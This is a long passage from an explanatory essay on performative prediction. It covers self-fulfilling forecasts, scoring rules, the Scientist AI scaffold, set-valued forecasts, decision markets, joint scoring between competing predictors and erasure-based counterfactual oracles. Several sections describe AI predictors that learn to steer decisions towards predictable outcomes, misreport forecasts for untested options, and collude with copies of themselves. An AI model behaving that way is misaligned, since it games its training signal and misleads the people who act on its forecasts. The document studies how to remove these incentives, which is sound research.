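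G(0.8) < (1/8)G(0.1) + (7/8)G(0.9),

so 0.1 and 0.9 cannot both score as badly as 0.8.

Under squared error, the expected losses are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, so 0.1 and 0.9 tie. They also tie under the logarithmic rule. The exponential rule described earlier, with G(p) = e^(Kp), favours 0.9, while its mirror image, with G(p) = e^(−Kp), favours 0.1. Both exponential rules are proper, so an engineer who considers only honesty has no reason to choose one over the other.

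A small change can also break a tie. If the bleak forecast came true at 0.05 instead of 0.1, its squared-error loss would be 0.0475 and the predictor would choose it. That choice would help to ruin the startup, and the predictor would make it because ruin is easier to predict than success. Choosing by score therefore restores the preference for predictable outcomes that a blind signal is supposed to remove.

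### A written rule outside the predictor

Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the Scaffold, the software around the Scientist AI Predictor. The Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement q, and the Scaffold looks for a q that satisfies

q = Q(success | do(output = q)).

If several figures satisfy the equation, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. The criteria Bengio and colleagues allow are calibration on the fixed record, the size of any mismatch between the two sides of the equation, and the Predictor's estimates of harm.

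In the startup example, all three candidates satisfy the equation exactly, so their mismatch is the same. The estimates of harm can distinguish them once someone has defined harm. If harm means that the company fails, the Scaffold should announce 0.9. If harm means that small investors lose their savings, 0.1 may be safer because fewer of them would invest.

The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast. Bengio and colleagues measure a forecast's harm as the increase in the log-odds of the harmful event compared with giving no answer. Announcing 0.1 raises the probability of failure from 0.6 to 0.9, which increases its log-odds by ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.79. If failure is the harmful event, the Scaffold withholds this forecast whenever its threshold is 1.79 or lower.

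When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest announcing one that roughly minimises the mismatch. This criterion refers only to accuracy, but it can affect whether a government steps in. In the earlier example, a deposit guarantee starts once the published forecast reaches 0.3 and cuts the probability of a run from 0.6 to 0.1. The smallest mismatch is 0.2, at a forecast of exactly 0.3, so the Scaffold announces 0.3 and triggers the guarantee. If the government instead acts only at 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 has a mismatch of 0.4, while 0.499 has one of 0.101. The Scaffold would then announce a figure just below 0.5, and the bank would go without its guarantee.

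An auditor could notice this and add a criterion about harm. That is the main advantage of making the choice with readable software, though the auditor still has to think of the case and trust the Predictor's estimates.

### Announcing a set

Heitzig proposes a rule under which the predictor announces a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A mathematical condition determines the set, so no case-by-case judgment is needed.

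The function f(C) gives the probability of the event after the predictor announces the set C. The empty set ∅ stands for declining to answer, so f(∅) is the no-information baseline, which is 0.4 for the startup. Requiring f(C) to belong to C ensures that the announcement comes true, but it doesn't determine a single smallest answer, because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition and have no members in common. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it but tells the founder nothing. The condition also doesn't cover readers who narrow the answer down, such as an investor who hears "0.1 or 0.9" and decides to believe 0.9.

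Heitzig therefore collects the reactions to every answer contained in C:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The predictor must announce a set C for which F(C) = C. This means that however readers narrow C, the resulting probability is still in C, and every probability in C would result from some way of narrowing it. Narrowing C to the empty set is allowed, so the baseline always belongs to C.

A smallest such set always exists, by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. The theorem needs only one property of F, which is that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). This holds because a larger set contains all the narrower answers of a smaller one, and perhaps more. The proof is short:

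1. Take every set C for which F(C) ⊆ C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one of them. Let L be the intersection of them all.
2. L lies inside each such C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this holds for every one of them, F(L) ⊆ L.
3. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L). So F(L) is itself one of the sets in step 1, which means that L ⊆ F(L).
4. Therefore F(L) = L. Any other set with F(C) = C is also among those in step 1, so it contains L.

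Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some single forecast is self-consistent when f is continuous, but it doesn't determine which one to use if there are several. Knaster and Tarski's theorem doesn't require continuity, and it identifies one particular set.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

To find the smallest set, a computer can start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly. The first step gives the baseline, the second adds the reaction to announcing the baseline, and so on. The number of narrower answers soon becomes unmanageable, because the set can have up to 16 members after four steps and 65,536 after five.

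The calculation is much easier if answers must be intervals. Heitzig assumes that f is continuous, that a higher single forecast never lowers the probability, and that announcing a range leads to a probability between the lowest and highest that its members would produce if announced alone. The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and correcting repeatedly.

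For the bank, the corrections start from the baseline of 0.20 and approach 0.25 without reaching it, so a computer needs a stopping rule. If it rounds the interval outwards to the nearest hundredth at each step, the interval grows from 0.20 alone to 0.20–0.22, then 0.20–0.24, then 0.20–0.25, where it stops changing.

The interval is slightly wider than readers need. If depositors react to a range as they would to a single figure within it, the probability of a run ends up between 0.22 and 0.25. The interval includes values from 0.20 to 0.22 only because it must also cover the probability of a run in the month when nobody gets an answer.

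### The equilibria it misses

The startup is a harder test. Corrections from the baseline of 0.4 lead down to 0.1, so the interval rule gives 0.10 to 0.40, and the founder never learns that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. Without the restriction to intervals, Heitzig's calculation gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. This set is awkward to report and also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9.

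Heitzig defends the omission for intervals by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline won't reach the better equilibria. Extending the interval to the nearest stable forecast would not work. With a baseline of 0.6, for example, the nearest stable forecast is 0.9, but announcing 0.6 leads to 0.54, which lies outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.9.

A small change in the baseline can therefore change the answer a lot. Under the interval rule's assumptions, a baseline of 0.79 gives a range of 0.10 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.90. The jump reflects a real tipping point, but nobody can measure a startup's prospects precisely enough to tell these two baselines apart.

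Heitzig's even-handed variant requires the set to contain the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the startup, the set runs from 0.10 to 0.90. This range leaves out none of those forecasts, but it is so wide that the founder learns very little from it.

### Reactions nobody has observed

All these calculations depend on how people would react to answers the predictor has never given. We see the outcome of only the answer it announces, and Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem. A predictor that reports probabilities in hundredths has 5,151 possible intervals to choose from, including single figures. Under the interval rule's assumptions, only the reactions to single figures are needed, but someone would have to check those assumptions against reactions to ranges too.

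Even reactions to published forecasts are difficult to measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) considers prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public forecast. During an election, donors and journalists see polls and debates as well as market prices. To isolate the effect of the price, researchers would need events that move the price without changing the candidates' real prospects, or statistical methods that the literature lacks. The paper leaves the size of the effect open.

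Missing data could again give the predictor discretion over what it reports. If its records contain only forecasts below 0.5, a response function that crosses the diagonal at 0.9 may fit them just as well as one that never rises that high. Under the even-handed rule, the predictor's guess between the two decides whether the founder hears "0.10 to 0.40" or "0.10 to 0.90". Heitzig would train the predictor on accuracy alone and block any learning signal from passing back through the search for the set. Training then wouldn't reward a convenient guess, but the predictor would still lack the outcomes needed to correct a wrong one.

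### Who does the choosing?

Heitzig says a rule fixed in advance removes the system's agency, because the system has nothing left to choose. The rule also treats high and low probabilities alike. If the founder asked for the probability of failure instead of success, she would get one minus the original answer.

The author of the rule still has a choice, and it affects the founder. In Heitzig's example, ambiguity unsettles the founder, and her reaction to a range with midpoint m and width w makes the probability of success

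f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

so that a wide range draws the outcome back towards the baseline. Announcing 0.10 to 0.40 then gives the startup a probability of success of about 0.22. Announcing 0.10 to 0.90 gives about 0.41, almost the same as saying nothing. Both rules are deterministic and open to inspection, and Heitzig calls the decision between the smallest set and the even-handed one "a real modelling decision".

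A fixed rule therefore moves the choice from the predictor to the person who writes the rule. This still helps, because that person chooses once, before knowing which founders will ask, and cannot easily favour one of them. A predictor with a hidden preference could influence the answer only by distorting its estimates of how people react.

But indifference to outcomes is questionable when one of them is a bank panic. Heitzig's rule would lead readers towards the panic whenever the baseline lay on that side of the tipping point, while a criterion about harm could reject the panic forecast. Heitzig offers the set as a way for the Scaffold to break ties without human judgement, but acknowledges that the Scaffold releases a single output. Engineers would have to redesign it to announce ranges, or somebody would have to pick one figure from the range, which is the decision Heitzig wanted to eliminate.

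## Forecasts conditional on a decision

Many forecasts influence events only because somebody acts on them. In the earlier example of the deposit guarantee, no single forecast of a run could be correct, because the forecast determined whether the government protected depositors. But a predictor could give two forecasts, putting the probability of a run at 0.1 if the government guarantees deposits and 0.6 if it doesn't. Both remain correct whatever the government decides after reading them.

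A conditional forecast predicts the outcome if somebody takes a particular decision. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed collecting such forecasts through decision markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager choosing between two software developers. The manager opens one betting market on whether developer A would finish on time if hired and another for developer B, and the prices serve as forecasts. After hiring one developer, the manager cancels all bets on the other and settles the remaining market when the project ends.

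### What conditioning removes

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 0.7. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.2. Any forecast above 0.7 is therefore too high and any other forecast is too low, so ordinary gradient updates push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that accounts for its own influence settles on exactly 0.7, the highest forecast that doesn't bring extra care. At that forecast, 90% of these patients die, and the predictor's expected squared-error loss is 0.13, the lowest available.

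With conditional forecasts, the predictor can report 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it, and the doctors can compare the two.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, state exactly when this works. Let F be the forecast, A the decision and Y the outcome. The target is forecast-invariant if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

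so that once we know the decision, issuing a different forecast makes no difference to the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and if no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If a causal diagram includes another route from forecast to outcome, then some mechanism consistent with the diagram leaves no correct conditional forecast at all.

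The bank in the newspaper example has such a route, because depositors who read "0.6 without a guarantee" may start a run before the government decides. The predictor would have to report to the government in private, or make its forecasts conditional on the depositors' reactions too.

Vague options cause a similar problem. Hudson imagines a diner who asks a predictor how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecast of a poor meal could lead the diner to order something cheap, which would help the forecast come true. Describing the options in more detail leaves the predictor less to influence but produces many more options to compare.

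### A lie that nobody tests

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive, because people see the outcome of only the option they choose. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to guarantee a bank's deposits and always takes the option with the lower forecast probability of a run. The true probability is 0.30 with a guarantee and 0.95 without one. The predictor's loss is the squared error of its forecast for the option the regulator takes.

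| Forecast with guarantee | Forecast without | Regulator's decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | Guarantee | 0.21 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | No guarantee | 0.0475 |

The second pair of forecasts scores much better, although it leads the regulator to leave a bank unprotected when a run is nearly certain. Because the regulator gives no guarantee, the false forecast of 0.96 for a run with one is never tested. The 0.95 forecast is tested and is accurate. As before, the predictor gains from an outcome that is easier to predict. Hudson's intensive-care unit has the same problem. If the predictor reports that the risk with extra care is slightly above 0.9, the doctors withhold that care, and the predictor's expected loss falls from 0.16 to 0.09.

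Ordinary gradient updates remove this incentive but may leave the error in place. If the forecast for a guarantee happens to start at 0.96, the regulator never offers a guarantee, so no outcome ever corrects the forecast.

In a decision market, traders can also gain by steering the decision towards the option whose price they can improve most. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager is choosing between two developers, and current prices put the chance of finishing on time at 60% for A and 80% for B. A trader believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader only corrects A's price, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader profits from having corrected A's price.

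The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem. They considered a single predictor and a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They called a scoring rule quasi-strictly proper if it gives the predictor a strict incentive to report honestly on the option it expects the decision maker to take, leads the decision maker to the option that is truly best, and never rewards lies about the other options. They showed that a rule can't meet this definition if it is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "run" and "no run" leaves the scores unchanged.

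The reason is easiest to see with two outcomes. Let G(p) again be the expected score of a correct forecast. Under a symmetric rule, G(p) = G(1 − p), so the predictor scores as well when a run is certain as when it is impossible. If the rule is also strictly proper, G is strictly convex, so it is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises towards both ends. The unprotected bank's probability of 0.95 is further from 0.5 than the protected bank's 0.30, so every symmetric, strictly proper rule gives the regulator's predictor an incentive to favour leaving the bank unprotected.

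### Random decisions and reweighted scores

Chen and colleagues found a way to keep the scoring rule symmetric by giving up the certainty of taking the best option. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the score by that chance.

Let r_a be the probability that the regulator takes option a after reading the forecasts. Let p_a be the forecast for that option and q_a the true probability of a run under it. If the regulator takes option a, the predictor's score is S(p_a, y)/r_a. The expected score is then

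Σ r_a × S(p_a; q_a)/r_a = Σ S(p_a; q_a),

where both sums run over all the options. The probability r_a cancels, so the predictor can't gain by changing it. Each forecast contributes as much as it would if the regulator could try every option and score them all, and honest forecasts are best. As with erasure, the influence term disappears from the expected score itself, so the method also works with policy gradients.

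For example, suppose the regulator takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. Honest forecasts have an expected reweighted loss of 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575. If the predictor reports 0.96 for the guarantee, the expected loss is 0.6456 + 0.0475 = 0.6931, because the regulator still offers the guarantee 5% of the time and the loss is then multiplied by 20.

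Random choice isn't enough without the division. In the same example with unweighted scores, the honest report has an expected loss of about 0.20 and the lie has one of about 0.08. Boeken and colleagues give a case in which the predictor gains by misreporting the option that the decision maker usually takes. The true probabilities are 0.5 for the first option and 0.25 for the second. One time in three, the decision maker picks an option at random. Otherwise they take the first option unless its forecast is at most 0.4 and the forecast for the second is at least 0.4. Reporting 0.4 for both has an expected loss of 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the truth. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary scoring rules fail in this way if the predictor's influence on the decision can take any form.

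Every option needs a positive probability because the outcome of an option that the regulator never takes can't affect the score. Two predictors that disagree only about that option would have the same expected score for every possible report, so no scoring rule could make honest reporting the unique best choice for both. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam (*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, 2014). Students will neglect any question that the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless it carries more weight to compensate.

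The method requires extra data and some bad decisions. The next table assumes honest forecasts for the regulator's bank. Its last column shows how many decisions an engineer needs to estimate the predictor's average loss with a standard error of 0.05.

| Chance of leaving the bank unprotected | Extra runs per 1,000 decisions | Standard deviation of the loss | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 0.65 | 170 |
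| 1% | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 6.4 | 16,000 |

Making the bad decision rarer prevents runs but makes the scores much noisier, because nearly all the information about that option then comes from a few heavily weighted cases. In the intensive-care unit, a 1% chance of withholding extra care would cause about seven additional deaths per 1,000 patients.

In a market, the weights also affect what the organiser may have to pay. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst possible payout grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero. For example, if the unweighted payout for an option could reach $1,000, the organiser must give that option a probability of at least 5% to stay within a $20,000 budget. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves this risk to a third party. Tradable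 contracts are also awkward, because their payouts depend on a probability that nobody knows at the time of purchase. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) studies how to build a market from such contracts. The scores can also train software. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses them to teach simulated agents with different pieces of information to make good joint decisions.

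The harder problem is convincing traders that the manager will follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who knows which developer is faster won't want to hire the slower one. If traders suspect that the manager will ignore an unwelcome draw, the old incentive returns. The method doesn't require a fixed rule for setting the probabilities, so the manager can read the final forecasts first and then choose any probabilities above zero, as long as the manager draws from them honestly and weights the scores to match.

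### Rewarding good outcomes

The impossibility result applies only to symmetric rules, so another solution is to reward the predictor for outcomes that the decision maker wants. Chen and colleagues mention the simplest version, in which a company pays an adviser a share of its profits and follows the adviser's recommendation. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, examines which payment rules lead an expert to be honest both in recommending an option and in forecasting its outcome.

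At the bank, a small change to squared error is enough. The regulator pays the usual score, −(y − p)², plus a bonus of 1 if there is no run. An honest forecast for an option with a run probability of q then has an expected score of

−q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = (1 − q)².

The expected score is 0.49 with the guarantee and 0.0025 without it, so the predictor now has an incentive to get the regulator to choose the guarantee. It also has an incentive to forecast that option's outcome accurately, because the bonus doesn't depend on the figure it reports. If the bonus is too small, however, the predictor can score better under the riskier option. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, the expected score is −0.06 when the risk is 0.80 and −0.0225 when it is 0.95.

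Boeken and colleagues give a general method that adds an ordinary accuracy score, multiplied by a small number Δ, to the decision maker's satisfaction. Both satisfaction and the accuracy score are measured from 0 to 1, and the expected satisfaction from any two options is assumed to differ by more than Δ, which is known. The accuracy term is then too small to change which option the predictor favours, but it makes an honest forecast for that option the only optimal one. If two options might be almost equally good, Δ has to be tiny, which makes the reward for accuracy tiny too.

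These rules let the regulator take the best option every time. But the signal is no longer blind, since by design it rewards the predictor for bringing about calm. That is safe only if the formula includes everything the regulator cares about. If the options included freezing all withdrawals, the predictor would recommend it, because a freeze makes a bank run impossible. Hudson objects that people find it very hard to write down everything they want, and that an outcome might change what they want or prevent them from reporting it.

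### Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson's own solution keeps the rule symmetric and lets the decision maker take the best option every time, but it needs at least two predictors. Each predictor's score is its ordinary score minus the average score of the others:

S_i = s(p_i, y) − average of s(p_j, y) over the other predictors.

These scores always add up to zero. For two predictors A and B under squared error, A's expected score is

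(p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)²,

where q is the true probability of a run under the chosen option. The uncertainty term q(1 − q) has cancelled, because it lowers both predictors' scores equally. An unpredictable outcome therefore no longer costs either of them anything.

The regulator takes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option with the best one. In the next table, both predictors correctly forecast 0.95 for the unprotected bank.

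| A's forecast with guarantee | B's forecast with guarantee | Regulator's decision | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Guarantee | 0 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.30 | Guarantee | −0.4356 | 0.4356 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | No guarantee | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors give false forecasts, either can do better by switching to the truth. The regulator then offers the guarantee, and the predictor with the true forecast wins. Making a bad option look better than it is also fails. If both predictors said that an unprotected bank had a risk of only 0.10, one of them could switch to 0.95. The regulator would still follow the other's forecast of 0.10 and leave the bank unprotected, and the predictor that switched would gain 0.7225.

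Hudson proves in general that if every predictor knows the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium between the predictors, the decision maker takes the best option and all the predictors forecast it honestly. A second theorem shows that this form of scoring is the only symmetric one that works for every possible set of preferences, apart from variations that add to each predictor's score an amount that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson concludes that training is unlikely to produce the right incentive by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

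The decision rule is more flexible. With two predictors, a regulator who wants to minimise the expected number of runs can average their forecasts, which may be easier to accept than ignoring the less favourable one. The regulator can also pick one predictor at random and use only its forecast. Someone who wants accurate forecasts for several options can randomise among only those and exclude unacceptable options, which Chen and colleagues' method has to include.

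Competition also makes a long list of options manageable. The decision maker can split the list in half, ask for forecasts to identify the better half, and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options. Alternatively, they can ask a predictor which option they will choose, then compare that option with all the rest in a single step.

### What the experiments showed

Hudson tested the method with small neural networks. Each network used eight variables describing the situation to forecast the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions. A separate network with random parameters supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker had random preferences and usually took the action with the best forecast. To create the worst case, Hudson deliberately included the influence term in training by counting the forecast's effect on the decision when computing the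 gradient.

The first experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of joint scoring. In one version, the network competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, it used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed against each other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the action the decision maker took. But accuracy averaged over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, as the networks learned to steer the decision towards predictable outcomes. The decision maker's satisfaction levelled off at about that point. Under both versions of joint scoring, accuracy and satisfaction kept improving, and the difference from ordinary training was statistically significant.

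For the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision and compared three ways of removing the manipulation. The first stopped the gradient from passing through the decision, which removes the incentive directly. Competition against an exact copy had almost the same effect, because two identical forecasts always tie, so neither can gain from a different decision and only the matching term in the formula is left. Competition between the two dropout forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than stopping the gradient did, and it left the decision maker better off, but its advantage over competition against an exact copy was not statistically significant.

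Hudson suggests that the small disagreements helped. Where two networks' forecasts differ, the more accurate network gains if the decision maker tests the forecasts by taking that action. This can bring an action back into consideration after a manipulative network has wrongly described it as bad. The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used squared error, added more competitors or first trained the networks on historical data. But they come from an artificial world with eight actions, where the gradient could track the predictor's influence exactly.

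### Private information and collusion

The same disagreements can also make the method reward a predictor for misreporting. Suppose the regulator has a third option, an emergency loan, under which the true probability of a run is 0.35. Both predictors correctly report 0.30 for the guarantee. Predictor B wrongly reports 0.90 for the loan, and A knows the true probability. If A reports 0.29 for the loan, the regulator chooses it, and A's expected score is 0.55² − 0.06² ≈ 0.30. If A honestly reported 0.35, the regulator would choose the guarantee and A would score zero.

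If B is careless, this threat is useful because it gives B a reason to avoid large errors about options the regulator is unlikely to take. But if B lacks information that A has, B can't correct the mistake, and A gains by steering the regulator to a worse option. The trader who steered the manager towards developer A exploited the same opportunity. Joint scoring removes the reward for predictable outcomes, but it can still reward a predictor for steering decisions towards subjects its rival understands less well.

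Hudson's theorems avoid this problem by assuming that all predictors share the same information. Two dropout forecasts from one model come close to meeting that assumption, and they don't require training a second model. In the toy experiments, it also made no difference when predictors had different information. But in a project report on the funding platform Manifund, Hudson wrote that a theoretical solution was unlikely without unrealistic assumptions.

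Collusion is a separate danger. If two predictors both report 0.96 for the guarantee, each scores zero, just as if both were honest. Each could raise its score by breaking the agreement, so predictors that optimize only their own scores have an incentive to break it. But if both also had a goal that was served by leaving the bank unprotected, they could keep the agreement and score no worse than if both were honest. Copies of one model might also make the same choice without communicating.

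If one predictor is honest and well informed, the others lose by colluding. Suppose two of three predictors falsely report a risk of 0.10 for the unprotected bank. The regulator believes them, but the honest predictor's expected gain is 0.7225 and each colluder's expected loss is about 0.36. Repeated training would discourage such false reports, but it would come too late to help that bank.

Cooperation among predictors can also help the regulator. When a regulator averages three or more forecasts, one honest predictor may be unable to move the average enough to change a bad decision. Hudson (2024), in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves that letting predictors form groups restores the good result, because all the others can then act together to expose a dishonest predictor.

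### Subtracting the uncertainty

Boeken and colleagues remove the uncertainty term without a second predictor. They estimate it from repeated outcomes and subtract it from the loss, so that the predictor pays only for the gap between its forecast and the true probability. Suppose the regulator takes the same decision for n comparable banks after receiving the same forecast f, and a share m of them suffer runs. The penalty is

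(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The first part tends to be too large, because m differs from the true probability by chance. The second part corrects for this on average, so the expected penalty is exactly (q − f)². For example, if three of ten guaranteed banks suffer runs, the penalty is −0.023 for a forecast of 0.30 and 0.017 for a forecast of 0.50. Individual penalties are noisy, but the method gives the right incentive with two or more banks.

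With this penalty, honest forecasts have an expected score of zero whether or not the regulator offers a guarantee, so the predictor no longer gains by reporting 0.96. But it also loses nothing by doing so, because the regulator still never tests that figure. To make honesty strictly better for every option, the regulator must again choose each option some of the time. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for each decision it scores, which a regulator facing a unique crisis doesn't have.

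If the target is forecast-invariant and every option has some chance of being taken, conditional forecasts also resolve the conflict between performatively stable and performatively optimal models. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, a single round of fitting finds a model that is both. The forecasts may change how often the regulator offers guarantees, but not what happens when it does. Retraining on new outcomes therefore gives the same forecasts, and no incorrect forecast can score better because the penalty measures only error.

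### Correlation or causation?

All these methods assume that the probability of a run given a guarantee is the probability that would result from issuing the guarantee. The two differ if the regulator knows something the predictor doesn't. Suppose half of all banks are weak, and the regulator can tell which ones and guarantees 90% of the weak banks and 10% of the sound ones.

| Probability of a run | With guarantee | Without guarantee |
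|---|---|---|
| Weak banks | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sound banks | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| All banks for which the regulator makes this decision | 0.455 | 0.17 |
| All banks, if a coin made the decision | 0.275 | 0.45 |

A guarantee helps both kinds of bank. But it is also a sign that the bank was weak, so a predictor that can't tell the two kinds apart will correctly report a higher probability of a run with a guarantee (0.455) than without one (0.17). Anyone who used these forecasts to choose a policy would abolish guarantees. Competition between predictors doesn't help, because it rewards both of them for reporting these same probabilities.

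People have argued for years about this problem in futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let decision markets choose government policies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post, describes a hypothetical market on whether Hillary Clinton's election would lead to a nuclear attack. In the example, whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power affects both the election and the risk of an attack. The market therefore puts the probability of an attack at one third if Clinton wins, even though her victory would not cause an attack.

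The blogger Dynomight revived the objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), arguing that even a market that gave perfect conditional probabilities would show only what to expect on learning of a decision, not what the decision would cause. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), pointing out that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem.

The bank example shows that prices can rank the options incorrectly, so the distortion matters even if, as some defenders of futarchy argue, only the ranking has to be right. A stronger defence is that the distortion arises only if the decision maker acts on information missing from the forecasts. If the regulator simply followed the published figures, a guarantee would reveal nothing new about the bank.

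Even then, traders may expect new information to arrive before the market closes. Suppose an emergency loan is equally likely to carry a 0.1 or a 0.9 risk of a run, and an audit will soon reveal which. The alternative has a known risk of 0.4. Traders know that the regulator will choose the loan only if the audit is favourable, and that otherwise the market will cancel their bets. They therefore price the loan's risk at 0.1 instead of 0.5. If the regulator has to decide before the audit is finished, the loan looks safer than the alternative even though its risk is 0.5.

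Random decisions fix this because a coin toss doesn't depend on anything about the bank. The regulator could decide by coin toss in a randomly chosen 1% of cases and cancel all bets in the other 99%. The prices would then estimate 0.275 and 0.45. This also removes the incentive to lie, because no forecast can influence the coin toss. The method resembles the erasure scheme, with a random decision in place of a hidden forecast, and it likewise discards most of the data. It would also leave some weak banks unprotected.

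A regulator who won't accept that can give the predictor all the information that will affect the decision, and ask about this particular bank. For a weak bank the forecasts would then be 0.50 and 0.80, which correctly favour the guarantee. But the regulator would have to disclose even hunches that are hard to put into words.

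## How outcomes caused by the predictor get back into its training

Hidden forecasts, fixed records and random decisions all keep a predictor's training separate from the outcomes its forecasts influence. A leak is any route by which those outcomes still affect the predictor's training or selection. Leaks can occur through the questions people ask, other predictors, later datasets, and the developer's choice of which model to keep.

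### Asking the same question twice

People still want to know an answer after an erasure hides it, so Rubi and Johannes expect users to ask the same question repeatedly, perhaps rephrased or broken into parts. Suppose the computer hides the answer to "Will there be a run on this bank in March?", but the newspaper prints the answer to "Will this bank get through March without a run?" Depositors can subtract the printed figure from 1 to get the hidden forecast. The grader then scores the predictor on a month in which depositors knew its forecast.

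An answer hidden for one version of a question can leak through another version, and this is likely when the computer makes a separate random draw for each. At an erasure rate of 1%, the other version's answer is public 99% of the time. If one question in ten has a second version, about 10% of the supposedly hidden answers leak.

Let λ be the share of hidden cases that leak. The probability of a run is 0.1 + 0.6p in those cases and 0.2 in the rest, so the expected squared-error loss is

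(1 − λ)[(p − 0.2)² + 0.16] + λ(0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p²).

A training method that keeps the influence term minimises this whole expression. The best forecast is p = (1 − 2λ)/(5 − 6λ) when λ is at most one half, and 0 when λ is larger. A method that drops the term makes the forecast match the average probability of a run in the scored cases, which gives p = (0.2 − 0.1λ)/(1 − 0.6λ).

| Share of hidden cases that leak | Forecast with influence term | Forecast without it |
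|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1% | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 25% | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.214 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.250 |

Small leaks do little damage at this bank because an extreme forecast still scores badly in the cases that stay hidden. Suppose publishing a forecast of 1 would make a run certain. That forecast would have no loss in leaked cases, but it would score best overall only if more than about 86% of cases leaked.

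Evolutionary search keeps the influence term here because it scores a predictor by the combined effect of all its answers. Policy-gradient training keeps the term if the predictor randomly draws one forecast and uses it for both versions of a question. The term disappears if the predictor draws a new forecast for each version, as in decoupled approval.

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid one form of this leak, which is asking a second predictor the same question after an erasure. Doing so would teach the first predictor E(F | E₁) instead of the intended E(F | E₁, E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the two predictors' erasure events. At the bank, if the second predictor's answer of 0.20 reached the newspaper, the first would learn to report 0.22.

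Banning identical questions isn't enough, because answers to different questions can be logically connected. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast of 0.30 for one bank and an expected total of 0.50 runs for that bank and its neighbour. Readers can work out that the hidden forecast for the neighbour is 0.20.

A single random draw for each bank and month, covering every question about that bank, would prevent rewording but not this subtraction. It would be safer to withhold all forecasts about all banks in one randomly chosen month out of a hundred. The share of withheld forecasts would stay the same, but the scores would be less informative because a financial crisis in that month could affect every bank.

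### Blind predictors that read one another

Even if nobody asks a predictor the same question twice, another organisation's predictor may answer it. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts a world in which its own answer stays hidden, but people in that world can still read the other oracle's answer.

Suppose two newspapers cover the bank, each with its own predictor and its own 1% erasure rate. When the first newspaper's forecast a stays hidden, depositors read the second newspaper's forecast b, and the probability of a run is f(b). The first predictor therefore learns a = f(b), and the second learns b = f(a). Starting from 0.20, their forecasts go through the same corrections as in Morgenstern's regress and approach 0.25. Including the rare months when both forecasts stay hidden lowers the result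 slightly, to about 0.249.

Both training signals are blind, because no forecast is ever scored against an outcome that it influenced. The pair still ends up near the self-consistent forecast, even though erasure was supposed to make each predictor estimate what would happen in a month without forecasts. In the earlier startup example, two such predictors would move from the baseline of 0.4 down towards 0.1.

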